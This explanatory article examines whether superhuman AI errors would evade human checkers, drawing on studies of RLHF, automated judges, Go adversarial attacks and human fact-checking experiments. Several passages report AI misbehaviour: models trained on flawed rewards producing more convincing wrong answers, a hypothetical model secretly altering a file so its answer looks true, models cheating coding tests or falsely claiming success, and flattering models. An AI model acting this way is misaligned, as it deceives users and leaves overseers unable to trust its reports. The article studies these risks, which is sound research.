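# Whether the errors of superhuman AI would escape human detection, and what that means for correcting them

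## What does it mean for an AI's error to be undetectable?

An undetectable error in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a wrong output that the people and tools checking it accept as right. Such errors matter because developers improve AI systems largely by finding faults and then changing the training or adding safeguards, which works only on faults that somebody finds. For a long time developers could assume that faults would be noticed, since any competent adult could see that a program had misread a sentence or mislabelled a photograph. That assumption becomes less certain as systems take on work at or beyond the level of human experts. Some researchers now argue that the most capable systems may make mistakes that people can neither anticipate nor recognise.

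How strong that argument is depends on what counts as an error, and on what would count as detecting one.

### Errors, checkers and miss rates

An error is an output that is wrong by the standard of its task, whether or not anyone notices. A program's translation that reverses the meaning of a contract clause is an error even if the parties never dispute it. The ground truth is the right answer, known independently of the system being judged, such as the entry in a land register or the result of a biopsy. A checker is any person, program or procedure that accepts or rejects an output, such as a newspaper's fact-checker, a spelling program or a rule that two officials must sign. An error is undetected when every checker applied to it has accepted it.

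A checker's miss rate is the share of real errors that it accepts. A proofreader who overlooks 15 of the 50 misprints in a manuscript has a miss rate of 30 per cent, but the proofreader can't calculate this without knowing the total number of misprints. One way to know the total is to plant the errors. In the work described in OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), trainers inserted bugs into computer code by hand so that they could tell whether a reviewer's comments had caught them. This gives a miss rate only for planted bugs, which may be easier or harder to detect than the mistakes a system makes unprompted.

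Whether an error can be detected also depends on who is checking and under what conditions. A pharmacist will immediately notice a prescription for ten times the usual dose, while the patient who collects it will not. The same pharmacist will miss some mistakes if given only a few seconds for each prescription, and finding a mistake after the patient has taken the tablets may not help. A claim that an error is undetectable therefore needs to specify the checker's skill, resources and deadline. An error that a tired reviewer misses in two minutes is a very different problem from one that no living specialist could find in a decade, but a log of accepted outputs would look the same in both cases.

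### Four kinds of undetectable error

Some errors cannot be detected by any available method, because the decision itself prevents anyone from observing the outcome that would reveal them. An employer who turns down an applicant never learns how that person would have done in the job. Bail decisions have the same problem. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out that once a court jails a suspect, nobody can verify a prediction that the suspect would have reoffended. Statistics over thousands of cases may suggest that a court jails too many people, but they don't settle whether it was wrong about a particular suspect.

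Other errors could be found, but finding them would take more work than anyone is willing to do. A tax office could uncover nearly every mistaken return by auditing them all. Instead, it audits a sample and accepts that mistakes in the rest will go uncorrected. AI makes this kind of error more common by producing more work to check. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect AI research agents to produce so much work that human reviewers come under pressure to hurry and therefore catch fewer errors.

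A checker with enough skill and money can still find an error too late. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) gives the example of a car that hits a wall before its driver can react. In its slower example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and the owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Forecasts have the same problem, because they can't be checked against the outcome until the event happens. Some large mistakes in science were also found late, though physicists, unlike Wiener's driver, had time to correct theirs. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to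 abandon it.

Finally, an error can be easy to find but go undetected because nobody checks for it. A household may overpay for electricity for years because no one compares the bill with the meter. David Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* describes a similar medical case, although there the doctors checking the AI make the mistake. An AI system finds a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one, so its finding is scored as an error. A year later, any specialist could diagnose the cancer. The score could then be corrected, but Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone will check.

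These cases call for different remedies. A larger budget helps catch errors that are expensive to detect, and a slower rollout helps with those that surface late. Errors in plain view can be caught by someone who thinks to check for them. Only errors that no available method can detect are undetectable without qualification, and even those may become detectable once someone invents a new test. The claim that an advanced system's errors will be undetectable is therefore far stronger if it refers to this last kind.

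### Superhuman at a task

The argument concerns "superhuman" systems, by which Manheim means systems far better than the top humans at some task. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long division but can't fill out a tax form. Wiener had already noted that a machine may "transcend man in the performance of tasks" without exceeding human intelligence, by working faster and more precisely. The learning programs of his day could beat their own programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, but they were clumsy at finishing off a won game.

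Chess illustrates how human checking can become unreliable once a system surpasses the best people. Manheim imagines testing chess programs in 1970, when Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but could not compete with grandmasters. Grandmasters could have graded the program's moves one by one, and their grades would have tracked real playing strength for decades. By the late 1990s this method would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the winning ones. Engineers now rank chess programs by having them play one another. The result of a game shows which player was better, but people cannot determine the ground truth for single moves, as Fluri and colleagues put it.

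In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history. In the second game, commentators took AlphaGo's move 167 for a blatant mistake. The program's developers explained that it maximised its probability of winning rather than its margin of victory, so it would give up points to make a lead safer. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one. The result showed who had played better over five games, but not whether move 167 was the best move on the board, and a professional who called it a mistake had no independent way to find out.

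An error can also go unnoticed in a game that the AI wins. In the second game of the 1997 match between IBM's Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov, then world champion, Kasparov resigned in a position he thought was lost. Analysis after the game indicated that Deep Blue had moved its king to the wrong square near the end and that Kasparov could have forced a draw, which he learned from friends the next morning. Kasparov could see the whole position and had every reason to look for a flaw, but he accepted the error as good play.

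A system can be superhuman at winning games and still make errors that a beginner would recognise, provided that someone looks in the right place. Fluri and colleagues examined Leela Chess Zero, an openly available chess program that plays far above human level. In a position from a master-level game, the program put Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a move, but after Black played it, the program put the chance at zero. Playing the best move should leave the estimate roughly unchanged, so even an amateur can tell that at least one of the two figures is badly wrong. Such lapses were rare. Across 400,000 positions, playing the recommended move shifted the evaluation by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, in about 0.03 per cent of cases.

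Unlike games, much of the work that people want from AI has no final score. If a system correctly prescribed a drug that doctors believed would harm the patient, the doctors would reject the prescription and never learn of their mistake. Manheim concludes that in such fields people may lose the ability to tell how good a system is at about the point where it overtakes them.

### Early statements of the claim

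Wiener made a version of the claim in *Science* in 1960. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine eventually, but he worried that because a machine can finish its task before anyone understands how it works, human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He was describing errors found too late, and the machine did not have to be cleverer than its operators to make them.

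OpenAI stated a different version in June 2024, when it presented a model that writes critiques of computer code. The company trains its ChatGPT models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the training favours the kind they prefer. OpenAI wrote that as the models improve, "ChatGPT becomes more accurate and its mistakes become more subtle". Trainers then find it harder to spot the remaining inaccuracies, and their comparisons become less reliable. OpenAI called this a fundamental limitation of the method, one that might grow more serious as models surpass the knowledge of anyone who could judge their answers. The announcement gave no figure for how the trainers' miss rate had changed from one model to the next, so the claim rests only on OpenAI's experience as a developer.

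Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the most sweeping version of the claim in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. In the edition MIRI last updated in May 2025, he writes, "There is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and a pivotal output is one powerful enough to decide whether humanity comes safely through the arrival of such systems. He argues that a plan that powerful must draw on facts about the world that the system has worked out and people have not, since otherwise people could have made the plan themselves. He concludes that people who lack those facts cannot trace all the plan's consequences, and so cannot confirm that it is safe before it goes ahead.

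This claim covers only outputs that could save the world but would be safe to use only after checking. People may still be able to check many of a superhuman system's less consequential outputs. He argued from first principles about systems that did not yet exist, and a single decisive plan that people could verify would refute the claim.

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues made the claim more testable by tying it to kinds of task. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria on which experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though some are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a body of experiments implies about the safety of an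 unreleased AI system. On such tasks they expect "systematic, undetected errors" from both human researchers and AI agents. They argue that the agents' errors will be harder to spot, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

### How better systems could leave more undetected errors

OpenAI's remark describes mistakes becoming fewer but harder to see. Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how these two changes can combine.

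Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the errors. They find 90 and miss 10. A better system then gives 1,000 answers with only 20 wrong, but its errors are subtler and the reviewers catch 30 per cent of them. They find 6 and miss 14. Detected errors have fallen from 90 to 6, while undetected errors have risen from 10 to 14.

| Invented case | Wrong answers in 1,000 | Share caught | Found | Missed |
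|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| Better system, much subtler errors | 20 | 30% | 6 | 14 |
| Better system, somewhat subtler errors | 20 | 60% | 12 | 8 |

The number of undetected errors is the number of answers multiplied by the error rate and then by the miss rate. For the older system that is 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.10, or 10. For the better system with much subtler errors it is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.70, or 14, because the error rate has fallen to a fifth of its old value but the miss rate has risen sevenfold. If the reviewers had caught half of the better system's errors, each system would have left 10 undetected. If they catch 60 per cent, as in the last row, the better system makes fewer errors and leaves fewer undetected. A lower error rate can therefore leave more or fewer undetected errors, depending on how much the miss rate changes.

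The people in charge see only the number of errors found. If they assumed that their reviewers still caught 90 per cent, they would infer from the 6 errors found that there were about 7 in all, with fewer than one missed, when the reviewers had actually missed 14. They would become more confident even though the answers they accepted had become slightly less reliable, from about 1.1 per cent wrong to about 1.4 per cent, assuming that the reviewers never reject a correct answer. Whether those 14 errors do more harm than the earlier 10 depends on what people use the answers for.

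## Why might a better system's errors be harder to find?

A better system leaves more undetected errors than its predecessor only if the miss rate rises faster than the error rate falls. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect the miss rate to rise.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss a plan to let AI agents do more and more alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Each generation of agents would help assess the next by estimating the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate were high enough, developers would deploy the new agent. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research have no hidden objective, but argue that these agents could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

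Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for expecting an agent's mistakes to be harder to spot than a person's: training favours work that looks right, the mistakes do not resemble human ones, there will be far more work to review, some of that work may rest on arguments that people cannot follow, and agents with the same training and data tend to make the same mistakes.

### How training on approval changes the errors

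Training pushes a model towards whatever earns reward, an effect called optimisation pressure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, asking a person about every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgements. They then train the original model to give more of the answers that the reward model scores highly. Errors that people notice score lower, so training makes them rarer, but it does nothing to discourage errors that people overlook, because answers containing them score as well as correct ones.

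Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are correct, 200 contain an obvious error and 100 contain a subtle one. The judges approve all the correct answers, 10 per cent of the obvious errors and 90 per cent of the subtle ones. They therefore miss 110 of the 300 errors, or 37 per cent. Now suppose that training shifts the model's output to match the mix of answers the judges approved. The next 1,000 answers contain only 136 errors, but 111 of them are subtle, and the same judges miss 102 of the 136. Their miss rate has doubled to 75 per cent because most of the obvious errors have gone. The model has still improved, and slightly fewer errors get past the judges than before.

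The result is worse if judges prefer subtle errors to correct answers, which may be hedged, unfamiliar or unwelcome. If they approve 90 per cent of subtle errors but only 80 per cent of correct answers, one round of training raises the number of missed errors from 110 to 124. Each further round multiplies the ratio of subtle errors to correct answers by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so after 17 rounds subtle errors outnumber correct answers.

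| Invented case, per 1,000 answers | Correct | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 700 | 200 | 100 | 110 |
| After one round, if judges approve every correct answer | 864 | 25 | 111 | 102 |
| After one round, if judges approve 80% of correct answers | 836 | 30 | 134 | 124 |

*When Your AIs Deceive You* describes one way a wrong answer could earn more reward than a right one. A user asks a question, and the model gives the answer the user wants and alters a file, where the user can't see it, so that the answer appears true. The user rewards the answer, and reinforcement learning makes the same behaviour more likely.

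In experiments, automated judges missed a larger share of errors after this kind of training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had small language models answer school mathematics problems, judge their own answers without an answer key, and train on those judgements. Zhou used a hidden key only to measure accuracy. Over 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed near 20 per cent. To check that the answers had changed and not only the judge, Zhou also scored them with a frozen copy of the original judge. On a smaller sample, the frozen copy accepted 65 per cent of one model's wrong answers before training and 89 per cent afterwards, although the number of wrong answers had barely changed. When Zhou rewarded agreement with the key instead, accuracy rose by about three percentage points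 and the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate.

A judge that starts out reliable can also deteriorate. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one model proposes changes to the training of other models, and a learned judge predicts which changes will help. The experimenters ran a separate set of proposals to measure how well they worked. At step 16 of training, 18 per cent of the proposals that a fixed judge favoured did worse than the average of their group. This rose to 46 per cent at step 64 and 55 per cent at step 128. When the experimenters recalibrated the judge during training, the figure stayed between 30 and 36 per cent. Recalibration therefore helps, but it requires some true results, which are scarce on hard-to-supervise tasks.

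### Does the same thing happen with human judges?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the first task, which tested reading comprehension, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five readers without time limits had already settled the correct answers. The researchers recruited 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right.

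The second task was programming. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. A fuller set of tests, averaging 34 per problem, determined the right answer. On both tasks, judges earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

Wen and colleagues trained the models on three rewards. For reading, one reward model imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and another imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because human judges in a pilot study relied on a few simple tests of their own. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across the three set-ups, while correctness barely improved. On questions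 that the model got wrong both before and after training, the judges missed a much larger share of the errors after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

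The judges were still careful. They used the full three minutes on the reading task with both models, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the untrained one (558 seconds against 540). But the trained model's errors were harder to spot. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, and they could pass all three to five tests that a judge wrote, whereas earlier wrong programs typically failed the first.

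Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, as a control. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which points to the flawed reward as the cause. A detection method based on a model's internal activity had been nearly perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on the errors of the models trained with the flawed reward.

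The reading half of this evidence has since become much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software cut each passage from roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 482. They had the language model GPT-4o compare the cut passages with the originals, and it classified 86 to 88 per cent of them as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The model in training therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model, which received none of the passage, couldn't recognise it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

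Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-preferences version with a newer base model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passage for both models. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed at about 50 per cent in the original. The reward no longer rose while correctness fell. When they cut the passage again, accuracy dropped to little better than chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The older base model or the way of prompting it therefore probably contributed to that pattern too. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the study with human judges.

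The programming result has held up better. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a second version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the programming effect. Wen and colleagues reply in the same document that widely used training software commonly cuts texts short, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid it. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people short of time cannot check long documents either.

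Everyone agrees that the human judges approved more of the trained models' wrong answers, but there is disagreement about whether ordinary training would produce such answers. The reading experiment shows that errors can become more persuasive when the judge who determines the reward cannot check the answer and the model has no way to get it right. Tasks are hard to supervise precisely because the judge cannot check the answers. But models should get better at finding the right answers as systems improve, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a capable model could earn approval by being correct.

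Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and write that it has already appeared in commercial systems trained on user feedback. Developers have noticed at least some such faults. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) lists this case among examples of models agreeing with users at the expense of the truth.

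### Mistakes unlike human ones

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate mistakes that do not resemble human ones with an imagined agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py. If the model under test can see the file name, it can detect that it is being tested, and the result loses its value. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer might not think to check for it, although the mistake takes seconds to correct. Other leaks would be harder to trace. Models can sometimes infer who wrote a text from slight clues in its style, and a reviewer would not normally check the style for hints that a scenario is artificial.

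Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, explain why existing safeguards may not suit AI errors. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do the same task for too long, and hospital staff count surgical instruments so that none is left inside the patient. Human mistakes also tend to cluster. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing the subject, so an examiner can learn a lot from a few questions. Schneier and Sanders argue that a language model's errors are scattered across subjects and worded as confidently as its correct answers. A model that can do a difficult business calculation may still be wrong about something as basic as what money is.

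Schneier and Sanders suggest two remedies. Developers could train models to make more human-like mistakes, for instance by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily, or they could build new safeguards that use machines' tolerance for repetition. A model can be asked the same question twenty times in slightly different words, which a person would soon refuse to answer, and its answers can be combined. Schneier and Sanders also point out that people share some of these apparent oddities, such as changing their answers when a pollster rewords a question. Their essay uses examples to describe the chatbots of early 2025, and does not measure how often reviewers miss strange errors compared with ordinary ones.

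A strange error can be very easy to spot. Schneier and Sanders mention chatbots that advised people to eat rocks, and training on approval would tend to remove errors like that. The strange errors most likely to survive are in places judges do not look, such as a file name. The first of Schneier and Sanders's remedies also calls for caution, because penalising errors that people find unintelligible would leave the plausible ones.

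Go programs have made mistakes that were both strange and obvious. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacking program trained against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Human amateurs can beat the attacker, yet it won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo running with enough search to be far stronger than any person. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, which a human player would have prevented. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

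KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it for practice and analysis, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. A Go expert on their team learned the method from records of the attacker's games and used it without computer help. The expert won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot the enormous advantage of nine free stones at the start.

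The weakness was hard to remove even after people had found it. KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, and the program learned to beat the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against this defence and two others. For the second defence, they alternated between improving the attacker and improving the defender for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the final defender, still won 81 per cent of games against it. The third defence used a different type of neural network, and that program also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach a novice to defend against the attack.

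KataGo's blunders were unforeseeable but not subtle. For years nobody thought to look for them, yet a competent player could recognise one as soon as it happened, and a systematic search for weaknesses found them. With a subtle error, such as the invented statistics in some of the reading answers, a person can examine the output that contains it and still miss it. The Go results are strong evidence that a superhuman system can have large weaknesses that its expert users have not noticed, but they do not show that such a system makes mistakes people would be unable to recognise. Go also has a final score, which exposed the blunder however confident the program had been, while a safety assessment has no such score.

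### More work, and arguments people cannot follow

Even if each piece of an agent's work were as reliable as a person's, a larger volume would contain more errors in total. Suppose a laboratory can review 20 papers a week and its agents produce 200. The reviewers must either leave 180 unread or give each paper a tenth of the usual time. Bowkis and colleagues add that when a safety assessment draws on hundreds of papers, there may be connections between the papers that no reviewer notices.

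A single error can also spread to later work. Researchers score progress in alignment with metrics, such as one that measures how much of its ability a strong model keeps when a weaker model supervises its training. People devised that metric, and agents already try to maximise it, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually devise their own. If reviewers missed a flaw in such a metric, all later work aimed at scoring well on it would inherit the flaw, even if each experiment was otherwise sound.

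People may also be unable to follow a better system's arguments at all. A solution for aligning a superhuman system may depend on concepts that people do not have, or on rules of thumb that an agent has learned from patterns in vast amounts of data. For example, an agent might declare a new system safe because its internal activity shows a pattern that has no human name but has accompanied good behaviour in a million earlier tests. A reviewer could confirm that count, but would need to understand why the pattern worked before to judge whether it will still indicate safety in a more capable system.

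Bowkis and colleagues write that errors in such arguments would be impossible to identify. That is too strong as a general rule, because people can sometimes test a conclusion without following the reasoning behind it, as when they let two chess programs play each other to see which is stronger. The claim is more plausible for safety assessments, where the obvious test is to deploy the system and see what it does.

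### The case for expecting fewer undetected errors

The simplest objection is that better systems make fewer mistakes, which limits how far they can mislead anyone. Zhou expresses this as a formula. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *m* the judge's miss rate and *r* the share of correct answers that the judge wrongly rejects. The judge accepts a(1 − r) + (1 − a)m of all answers. Subtracting the share that are actually correct gives the amount by which the judge overrates the system:

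(1 − a)m − ar

A judge can overestimate a system's accuracy, a, by at most 1 − a. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, the judge can overrate it by no more than one percentage point, however convincing its errors are.

Zhou's measurements fit this. In the main experiment, accuracy was near 20 per cent because Zhou had deliberately prevented the models from reasoning step by step, and the judge overrated the model by 74 points after training. When a model could reason and started out 84 per cent correct, the judge overrated it by about 9 points after training. On a set of factual questions where the model was 89 per cent truthful, the judge slightly underrated it. However, the formula treats all errors as equally serious, and the judge in the 84 per cent case still accepted 54 per cent of the wrong answers. That may be tolerable in a homework helper, but in a safety assessment one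 wrong conclusion could lead to the deployment of a dangerous system, so the chance of missing that error matters more than the average overrating.

Many errors may also be random, and random errors are easier to expose. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into bias, which recurs on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Running the task again can often fix errors from variance, because the answers disagree. The paper discusses the theory that more intelligent systems become less coherent, and in one artificial test environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew. If that holds generally, the repeated questioning that Schneier and Sanders recommend will catch a good share of a capable system's mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues worry about systematic errors, which would be the same each time.

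The errors of present systems also give the sceptics some support. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many are relatively easy to catch, and their examples are fairly crude. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. A supervisor who knows a task is impossible needs no special skill to see that a claim of success is false.

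Greater capability reduces errors unevenly. According to *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), larger models begin a long answer with better factual knowledge than smaller ones, but their reliability falls more steeply as the answer continues. A reader who checks the opening paragraphs and finds them sound may trust the rest too much. Training for other qualities can also add errors. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models retrained to sound warmer had error rates about 5 to 9 percentage points higher on four sets of questions, and error rates rose in models of every size tested.

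### Which premises have good support

The best-supported premise is that training against a fixed, imperfect judge makes the remaining errors harder for that judge to catch. Zhou's control, which rewarded correct answers, links this effect to the reward. There is much less evidence on human judges. The programming experiment supports the same conclusion, but it involved ten students, one small model and a training set-up with known flaws.

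There is also good evidence that very capable systems can make mistakes that nobody thought to look for. The claim that they can make mistakes nobody could recognise, even when looking straight at them, is extrapolation. So is the prediction that alignment research will come to depend on arguments humans can't understand, which Bowkis and colleagues say only "may" happen. AI agents will almost certainly produce more work than people can read carefully. How much that raises the share of errors that reviewers miss depends on how laboratories organise their reviews.

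The least tested premise is that errors become harder to find as systems become more capable. Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training on a flawed reward, rather than weaker models with stronger ones. Zhou trained models of three sizes, and after training their judges accepted 89, 93 and 89 per cent of wrong answers, from the smallest model to the largest. These figures show no trend, but each model was its own judge, so the judge grew with the system it judged. Human reviewers will not grow in this way. A direct test would give the same people the same tasks and time limits, with work from successively stronger systems.

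## How well do people catch AI errors today?

To measure how often people miss AI errors, experimenters need errors that they know about and the checkers do not. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people specialist questions with settled answers and let them consult an AI system that was right on three questions in four. They told participants that the system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", which is about as much as most users of such a system know.

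### People questioning a chatbot

For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people from an online panel. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed an answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 about the problem, and then answered again, spending a median of about seven minutes on each question.

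Participants were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent of the time after talking with the chatbot. They would have scored 75 per cent by accepting the answer the chatbot gave when asked directly.

The chatbot's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, one for each participant. People ended up right in 72 of these and missed the other 120, a miss rate of 62.5 per cent if undecided answers count as misses. The chatbot was right in the remaining 576 cases. People's overall score of 71 per cent implies that they ended up wrong or undecided in about 100 of those, which is more than the 72 errors they corrected.

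Some of the 72 successes had little to do with the participants' checking. Recchia and colleagues read the conversations and found that in 20 of them the chatbot had switched to supporting the right answer. Another 12 involved slips, outside knowledge or no useful information. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the 192 cases, people had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from several lines of questioning, or both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work on a system that is consistently wrong or that deceives competently.

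People had some sense of when to be wary, but the conversation still made wrong answers more believable on average. It multiplied the odds they gave to the chatbot's answer by about 4.5 when the answer was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong (geometric means).

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A person who has heard that a system is usually right may show both, first leaning towards its answer and then looking for reasons to agree.

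One way to counter this is to make people consider the other side. Half the participants read the chatbot's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They were not reliably more accurate overall than the other half, but they did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so the result needs replicating.

### Online research that made people surer of wrong answers

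Seven minutes with a chatbot is a weak test of human checking, so Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to the web in their second experiment. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. For each question, participants stated their confidence in each possible answer, read an answer and explanation written by GPT-4, and stated their confidence again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final judgement. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

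Participants without the list were right 74 per cent of the time and those with it 73 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75 per cent of the time, so the participants did no better as a group than if they had accepted every answer without checking it. They spent roughly 1,700 hours on research, at 20 minutes a question.

People became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing research, even when those answers were wrong. The last 39 participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer, also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

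Some increase in confidence would be reasonable after a check that finds nothing wrong. Suppose an answer rests on six claims, and a wrong answer contains exactly one false claim. A reader who checks three claims at random has an even chance of missing the false one. If three answers in four are right to begin with, an answer that survives the check is right with probability

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 0.86

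The same check would expose half of the wrong answers, so the reader's average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75 per cent to about 43 per cent. In the experiment, it rose. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. Misleading web pages on those questions could have had a similar effect.

Ten more people did the same work without seeing any AI answers and averaged 73 per cent. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50 and 58 per cent. Scores varied far less among participants who saw only GPT-4's answer, clustering closely around its own 75 per cent, as they would if most people usually deferred to it. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers lowered the best researchers' scores, and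 Recchia and colleagues did not assign them to this group at random.

These experiments tested people without specialist training on two-choice questions, using models from 2023. Time, web access and money did not by themselves make them good at finding the models' errors. Specialists might have caught many of the same errors at a glance.

### An earlier result that looked more hopeful

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. This suggested that people could get useful work from a model while correcting its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and proposed instead that participants had answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

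That strategy can raise scores without anyone detecting an error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 per cent of a set of questions, and a model gets 60 per cent right, both among those questions and among the rest. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model's answers to the rest, they score 30 + 0.7 × 60, or 72 per cent, 12 points more than the model. If a later model gets 95 per cent right, the same strategy scores 96.5 per cent, a gain of only 1.5 points. The gain disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

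On the factual questions in Bowman and colleagues' data, people who ended up right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, against 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination exposed errors, longer conversations might have ended in right answers more often. But people may also ask more about questions they find hard, so the extra questions may still have helped. The pattern also does not appear in the reading-comprehension half of the data, where people working with the model again beat the model alone. The proposed strategy therefore explains at most part of the earlier success.

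Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but adding people usually made the results worse when the AI outperformed them. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that human review will improve the output of a system better than its reviewers.

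### Specialists checking research mathematics

Mathematicians are among the people best equipped to check an argument, since every step of a proof is supposed to follow from earlier ones. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten questions from their own unpublished research, and invited anyone to try AI systems on them. They had already solved all ten, with proofs of about five pages or less, and kept the solutions encrypted until 13 February. They set no formal grading scheme. A question may have several valid proofs, so an expert has to read each attempt rather than compare it with a known solution.

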